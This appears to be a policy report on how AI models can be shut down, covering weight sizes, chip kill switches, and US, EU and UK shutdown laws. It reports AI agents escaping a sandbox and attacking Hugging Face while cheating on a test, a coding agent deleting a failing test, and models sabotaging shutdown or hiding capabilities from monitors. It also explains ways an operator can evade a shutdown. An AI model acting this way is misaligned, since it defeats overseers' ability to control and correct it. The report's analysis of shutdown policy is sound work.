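A model's weights have to fit into a computer's memory for the model to run at a useful speed. The calculation is simple:

**memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, and users can compress it to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

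The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a large open-weight model, on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters. If it has 1.05 trillion, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An accelerator, the kind of processor that runs most large models, may have 141 gigabytes of memory, in which case the weights need eight accelerators. Together these have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 for working memory, including the text the model is processing. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight processors.

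The model includes 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. Each step uses only four of these and one shared expert, and involves about 52 billion parameters. This reduces the calculation but not the memory required, because the next step may need a different four.

| Model | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 2,100 GB: 15 accelerators | 1,050 GB: 8 accelerators | 525 GB: 4 accelerators |
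| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB: 1 accelerator | 27 GB: a powerful laptop | 13.5 GB: a laptop with 24 GB of memory |

These numbers cover only the weights, so a real system needs somewhat more memory. But the smaller model, when compressed, would fit on a 16-gigabyte memory stick that its owner could carry across a border.

A government has some chance of finding the larger model. A server with eight accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the seller probably has a record of the buyer. The server also draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, which an electricity supplier might notice in a small flat. That load would not stand out in a factory or university, so the government would need sales records or a tip to find the server there.

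The boundary between the two kinds of deployment isn't sharp. Someone with a lot of ordinary computer memory can run a very large model slowly with few accelerators or none. But an operator who wants hundreds of agents working at once, like the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, cannot run them on one laptop. Small deployments are hard to find by their hardware, but they also do less work per hour.

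### Who can still stop it

The operator can pull the plug on its own machine, provided that it has kept track of every copy. Someone else has to act if the operator is unwilling:

| | Large model on eight accelerators | Small model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Cloud provider | Can suspend the account if the operator rents the machines | Has no control over it |
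| Electricity supplier | Can cut off the building, along with everything else in it | The laptop switches to its battery and can charge elsewhere |
| Police | Can seize the server with a warrant, once they have an address | Can seize the laptop, once they have found its owner |

When the machines are rented, the provider can suspend the operator's account, as Amazon did with Parler, but the operator can take the weights to another provider. Cutting the electricity to a shared building would cut off everyone in it, and it may not stop a server that has a backup generator. The electricity supplier would also need a legal reason to disconnect a customer who pays the bill.

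Seizure is the most complete of these measures because it physically removes the machine. However, any backup of the weights would remain, and the police have to find the machine first. To find a laptop, they would probably have to start with traces of the agent's activity, such as the bank account that receives stolen money or the internet address from which it sends emails. This ordinary detective work may take weeks.

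A regulator can order an insurer that operates openly to halt its AI agents, whether the insurer rents a closed model or runs an open-weight one on its own machines. Operators who hide are much harder to stop, especially those who need only a small model.

### Switches in the chips

Some American politicians want to use the chips themselves to help with enforcement. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to check their location and not start under certain conditions, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. The aim was to stop chips from being smuggled to China, not to shut down harmful AI services.

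A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply proves much less, because the network may be slow. The check doesn't stop anything unless somebody acts on the result.

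Remote disabling would go further. The manufacturer or a government could send a command that stops the chip, or the chip could need regular permission from outside to keep running. An operator could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Requiring permission could stop a large model even on a hidden, disconnected server, because the chip would stop when its permission ran out. Either method would stop everything running on the chip, including harmless programs.

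The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is close to becoming law but does not require a kill switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the bill as mandating location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling. The wording of the March bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports ZDNet. It requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, and on-site audits or inventories count as one.

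Under that text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though the department could make its visits unannounced.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

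The chip industry has become less sceptical that chips can be tracked. In March its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But shortly before the agreement in Congress, it announced that foreign companies renting out its AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits.

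Nvidia argued against kill switches in August 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company over an alleged backdoor in its H20 chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that there was any backdoor. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who learned to operate it could disable many machines. Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres.

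Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with the system. He also rejected a comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. He wrote that a switch in a processor would be like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake.

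Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the security argument is strong against a single secret shutdown command that works on every chip. The argument is weaker against a publicly documented system that covers only data-centre chips and needs approval from several parties. Such a system would protect hospital scanners better, though a mistake could still shut down a large cloud. The argument hardly applies to location checks, which cannot switch anything off. Nvidia now sells its own tracking software.

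Even a perfect off switch built into chips would miss many deployments. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and laptops would probably not be covered. An operator could also buy chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of a model that nobody can recall depends on what it can do, and the most capable models are still closed. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it ranked ahead of other open-weight models. Mistral claims that its Large 4 scores highest among Western open-weight models on the same index, but acknowledges that Chinese models score higher.

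A gap in points does not translate directly into months, but it gives governments and developers some time to prepare. If, a year after Fable 5's release, an open model matched it, a letter like June's could not take the open model offline, but defenders would have had that year to repair the software flaws that both models can find.

Safeguards are also harder to maintain on open models. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 applied to every user at once. Mistral says that in its own tests, Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. If somebody finds a way around those refusals, Mistral can publish an improved version but cannot make people install it. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less.

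### Freedom from a remote switch

Many users choose open models partly because no one can switch them off remotely. Hugging Face used one in July when commercial models blocked its requests, and an order like the one against Fable 5 could not have cut off its access to that copy. When DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, anyone who had downloaded the company's open weights could keep using them.

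A local copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so no supplier can replace it with a model the owner has not tested. But the owner has to install security updates and watch for misuse, because no developer sees the requests or warns the owner of problems.

This freedom poses little risk to the public when the operator is a hospital or an insurer, since a court or regulator can still order it to stop. The risk is greater when the operator is a criminal whom nobody can find. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot give this freedom to hospitals and withhold it from criminals, so it has to judge the risk before release. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own API on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later, so it could still have withdrawn the model in between.

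## The AI Kill Switch Act and other laws that would let governments order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had to use export law to get Fable 5 taken offline. On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to create a power specifically for shutdowns. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

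Lieu and Moran cited the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had made the breach public, which may be why the bill fits the breach poorly.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill would cover models developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a model, or a system that contains one, and offers it to others through an API or a similar service, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions of both the model and the company within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year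 after that.

If an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 40 million hours of use, enough to run 20,000 chips for about 12 weeks. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing and stay below the limit until DHS changed it.

The revenue test has a more serious flaw, because it is unclear which revenue counts. The $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous year, which could mean one particular model or all of a company's large models together. Under the first reading, the newest models would be outside the law for their first months on sale. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. Under the second reading, a big developer would qualify on revenue from its older models. DHS might settle this by rule, but Congress could do it by changing a few words.

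The insurer with 200 claims agents would not be covered, because it uses a model but doesn't sell access to one, so DHS could not order it to halt the agents.

### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would have to require some abilities and consider requiring others:

| DHS must require the ability to | DHS must consider requiring the ability to |
|---|---|
| Stop the model from processing requests | Slow the model down, or limit its users or computing power |
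| End users' access | Disable one capability |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk | Suspend the model |
| Shut the model down | Move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents throttling, or slowing a model down, as a firm requirement, but the bill lets DHS decide whether to require it. The bill calls its milder measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", close to the term O'Brien and his colleagues used in 2023 for much the same tools. Of these measures, a hospital would care most about a working backup, since it lets staff carry on while the faulty model is off.

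### When DHS could give an order

The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds, and all of them must happen outside testing:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
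- The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include ignoring instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and programmers see this fairly often. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS probably couldn't shut down a model over a deleted test, but the definition gives officials a lot of discretion.

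The bill would also let DHS act only after a model has caused an incident, not merely because it could help criminals. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the Fable 5 order, but that order concerned a jailbreak, and nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused any damage. Under the bill, DHS would have had to argue that the model had altered its own safety restrictions, which would have been a weak argument.

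### The company pulls the switch

DHS would not get a button. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. The steps are:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and issues the order.
2. The company carries it out, keeps the model's weights and operating records, and tells users how the order affects them, as far as practicable.
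3. The company confirms to DHS that it has complied.
4. DHS checks this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. DHS reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

The DHS check is worth having. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that every job using the research model's family was off, then found another version six days later. A DHS inspector might not have found it sooner, but the prospect of an inspection would have given the company a reason to look harder before signing a confirmation.

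A company that breaks the law, for instance by having no working switch, could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would be almost 15 times that. For a company with $50 billion a year in revenue, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which is painful but affordable for a while. DHS would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

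The bill would give a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to DHS, so the report could arrive two weeks into an emergency.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

It is unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach. The agents escaped their sandbox and pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, which sounds like a loss-of-control scenario, but the breach began inside ExploitGym, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could point to its own statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents alongside the exclusion. I think most readers would agree that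 DHS has the better argument, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

The larger obstacle is that the bill covers only models a company offers to others. About 35 of the 700 attacking agents used a model that OpenAI sold, and the rest used its unreleased research model.

The testing exclusion is useful because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn about it, and a law that treated every such result as an incident would discourage this testing. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, and by covering models that a company uses internally.

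### A copy hosted by a cloud provider

Suppose Amazon hosts the dangerous model in Bedrock. Amazon operates the model and sells access to it, so DHS could send the order straight to Amazon if it had earned $500 million from the model in the previous year. A smaller host that had earned $50 million would be outside the law, so DHS would have to order the developer to act, and the developer would have to ask the host.

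The bill does not specify whether a developer's duty to be able to stop its model covers copies running on other companies' machines. If the duty does cover them, developers would need shutdown rights in their hosting contracts, which would be an improvement. When DHS updates the definitions, it must consider how developers release their weights, but no rule or contract could recall weights once they are openly released.

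### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill, H.R. 9925, on the same day. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is mostly about safety reports and audits, but Section 8 contains a shutdown power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
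| Models | Over $100 million of computing, and $500 million of revenue | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with no minimum revenue |
| Grounds | An incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Who must obey | The company named | The developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them |
| How long the order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable |
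| Maximum fine for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal penalties if wilful |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

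This bill could have covered OpenAI's research model, but Commerce would still have had to show that damage on that scale was foreseeable. That is far from obvious for a breach in which the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The bill would also deal better with the copy in Bedrock, since Amazon would be acting in concert with the developer if it knew of the order and kept serving the model. Orders would normally cover modified versions too, including compressed ones.

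*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, welcomes the power over internal use but finds the warning system weak. The bill requires independent auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but only about five developers are large enough to need such an auditor. Smaller developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but no one is required to pass those reports to the Secretary. The commentary also says the bill includes no power to demand documents. H.R. 9917 would let DHS demand documents and compel testimony.

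### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors for the bill as of 19 October, of whom only Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida are Republicans.

Since the summer, Lieu has been pressing for a vote in 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. If this one does, Lieu will be in a stronger position to reintroduce it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party won both chambers that month.

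Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so a shutdown law would need either President Trump's consent or support from many Republicans. It would also compete with other AI bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, and describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

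### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The duty would have applied even if the developer didn't sell the model, so it would have covered a research model like OpenAI's.

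SB 1047 would also have applied to operators of very large computing clusters, capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down all the resources it was using to train or run models. This resembles the EU's trading rules, under which both the firm and the exchange have a switch. The operator's switch would have been less precise than the developer's, because it would have acted on a customer's machines rather than on one model.

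The Attorney General would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction, because no state agency would have had the power to order a shutdown. This is slower than an order from DHS, but it requires a judge to decide before any shutdown.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller models can do harm, as the market for fake nude images shows. But the insurer doesn't need a law to stop a small model running on its own computers, so it made some sense to start with the developers whose models thousands of companies share.

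### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it divides the duty to stop an AI system among several parties. The Act applies in stages, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
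| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | The same dates |
| 79 | National authority | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and can ban the system from the national market if the operator does not comply | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

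The authorities therefore have their powers now, but companies' duties to stop high-risk systems do not begin for more than a year. The delay also weakens Article 79, which national authorities can use against systems that break the Act, because most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For now, the article is mainly useful against practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, and against breaches of its transparency rules.

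Article 79 is also too slow for an emergency, such as AI agents attacking a hospital. The authority has to evaluate the system first, and can then give the operator up to 15 working days to comply. This procedure is much better suited to problems like a biased recruitment tool.

Article 93 is the closest European equivalent to the American bills, because it applies to developers of models like Fable 5. The Commission "requests" a withdrawal, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider would have to take the model off the EU market but could keep selling it elsewhere.

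Article 26 of the EU AI Act would probably not bind the insurer even in 2028, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling car damage claims.

### Britain's rejected switch

British proposals centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in 2026. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it and the government did not. The amendment would have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement for exercises, which are a good idea because an untested switch may not work.

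In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea because the same models would still be available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

That is a poor answer to agents running in a data centre in Slough, which British police could reach in an hour. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the amendment but told ITPro that Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers also lets other countries switch off British services (*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo competes with those suppliers, but the June order supports his point.

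Sobel also introduced a private member's bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI able to damage British security by neutralising or circumventing "relevant human authorities". Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

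In October the government moved partway towards its critics' position by proposing its own new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms. Inspection could help officials notice a problem, and noticing the problem took far longer than any other step in the Hugging Face case. The government would struggle to enforce these powers against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

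### Arguments for and against a state power

Lieu's office argues that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working off switch. A legal duty would at least make somebody responsible for the switch before it was needed. Developers may have strong reasons to keep one without a law, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of the letter. But Knight Capital also had strong reasons and still had no procedure for halting its router.

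The bill's supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is strong support for making companies build a switch, but much weaker evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government could use such a law quickly against a cyberattack. The July breach supports his view, because nobody knew who should receive an order. The power would be more useful when a company knows about a problem and carries on, as OpenAI did after the June alert. DHS could act in such a case only if it heard about the alert, and the bill's testing exclusion might well prevent that.

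Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. A detailed checklist could have this effect, but a shutdown duty is less likely to, because a company either can stop its model or can't, and customers can hardly compare developers on this before an emergency. Reason adds that years of approvals and paperwork held back America's commercial drone industry. The comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 does not require approval before a company releases a model.

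The most serious objection is that an administration could use the power against a company it dislikes. Judge Lin found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech when it blacklisted the company. Under H.R. 9917, officials who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could call them an unintended goal and order the developer to restrict the chatbot. The order would have to be proportionate, a court could review it, and Congress would get a report, but the bill does not require DHS to publish its reasons.

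Supporters can reply that the government already has such powers. It used an export letter against Fable 5 and a procurement law against Claude, though neither underlying statute was written for AI shutdowns. A dedicated law with clear grounds would be an improvement if it replaced these methods, but H.R. 9917 would only add to them. The FRONTIER Act is clearly better on this point because it would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still claim another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign armies, but a developer could challenge that claim in court.

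### Review before an order takes effect

H.R. 9917 provides for no review before an order takes effect. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The model could therefore be off for a week before this process ended. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

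The FRONTIER Act gives a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before Commerce issues an order, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides there is no time. The developer can then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and Commerce has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, Commerce must show its evidence and prove its case. But no court may suspend the first order before Commerce issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. An outage as long as Fable 5's 18 days could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

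Sobel's amendment would have given data centres as much notice as possible and let them go to the High Court. In the EU, an operator normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority takes an Article 79 measure, though the authority can skip this in urgent cases.

To be useful, an emergency order has to take effect before a full hearing, but it does not have to stay in effect for weeks on one official's word. Congress could make an order lapse after 72 hours unless a judge found enough evidence to continue it, much as a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires within days. The judge would only need to decide whether the government had a serious case, not how dangerous the model was. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence on the evening of Friday 12 June. Under such a rule, they would have had to present that evidence to a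 judge by Monday.
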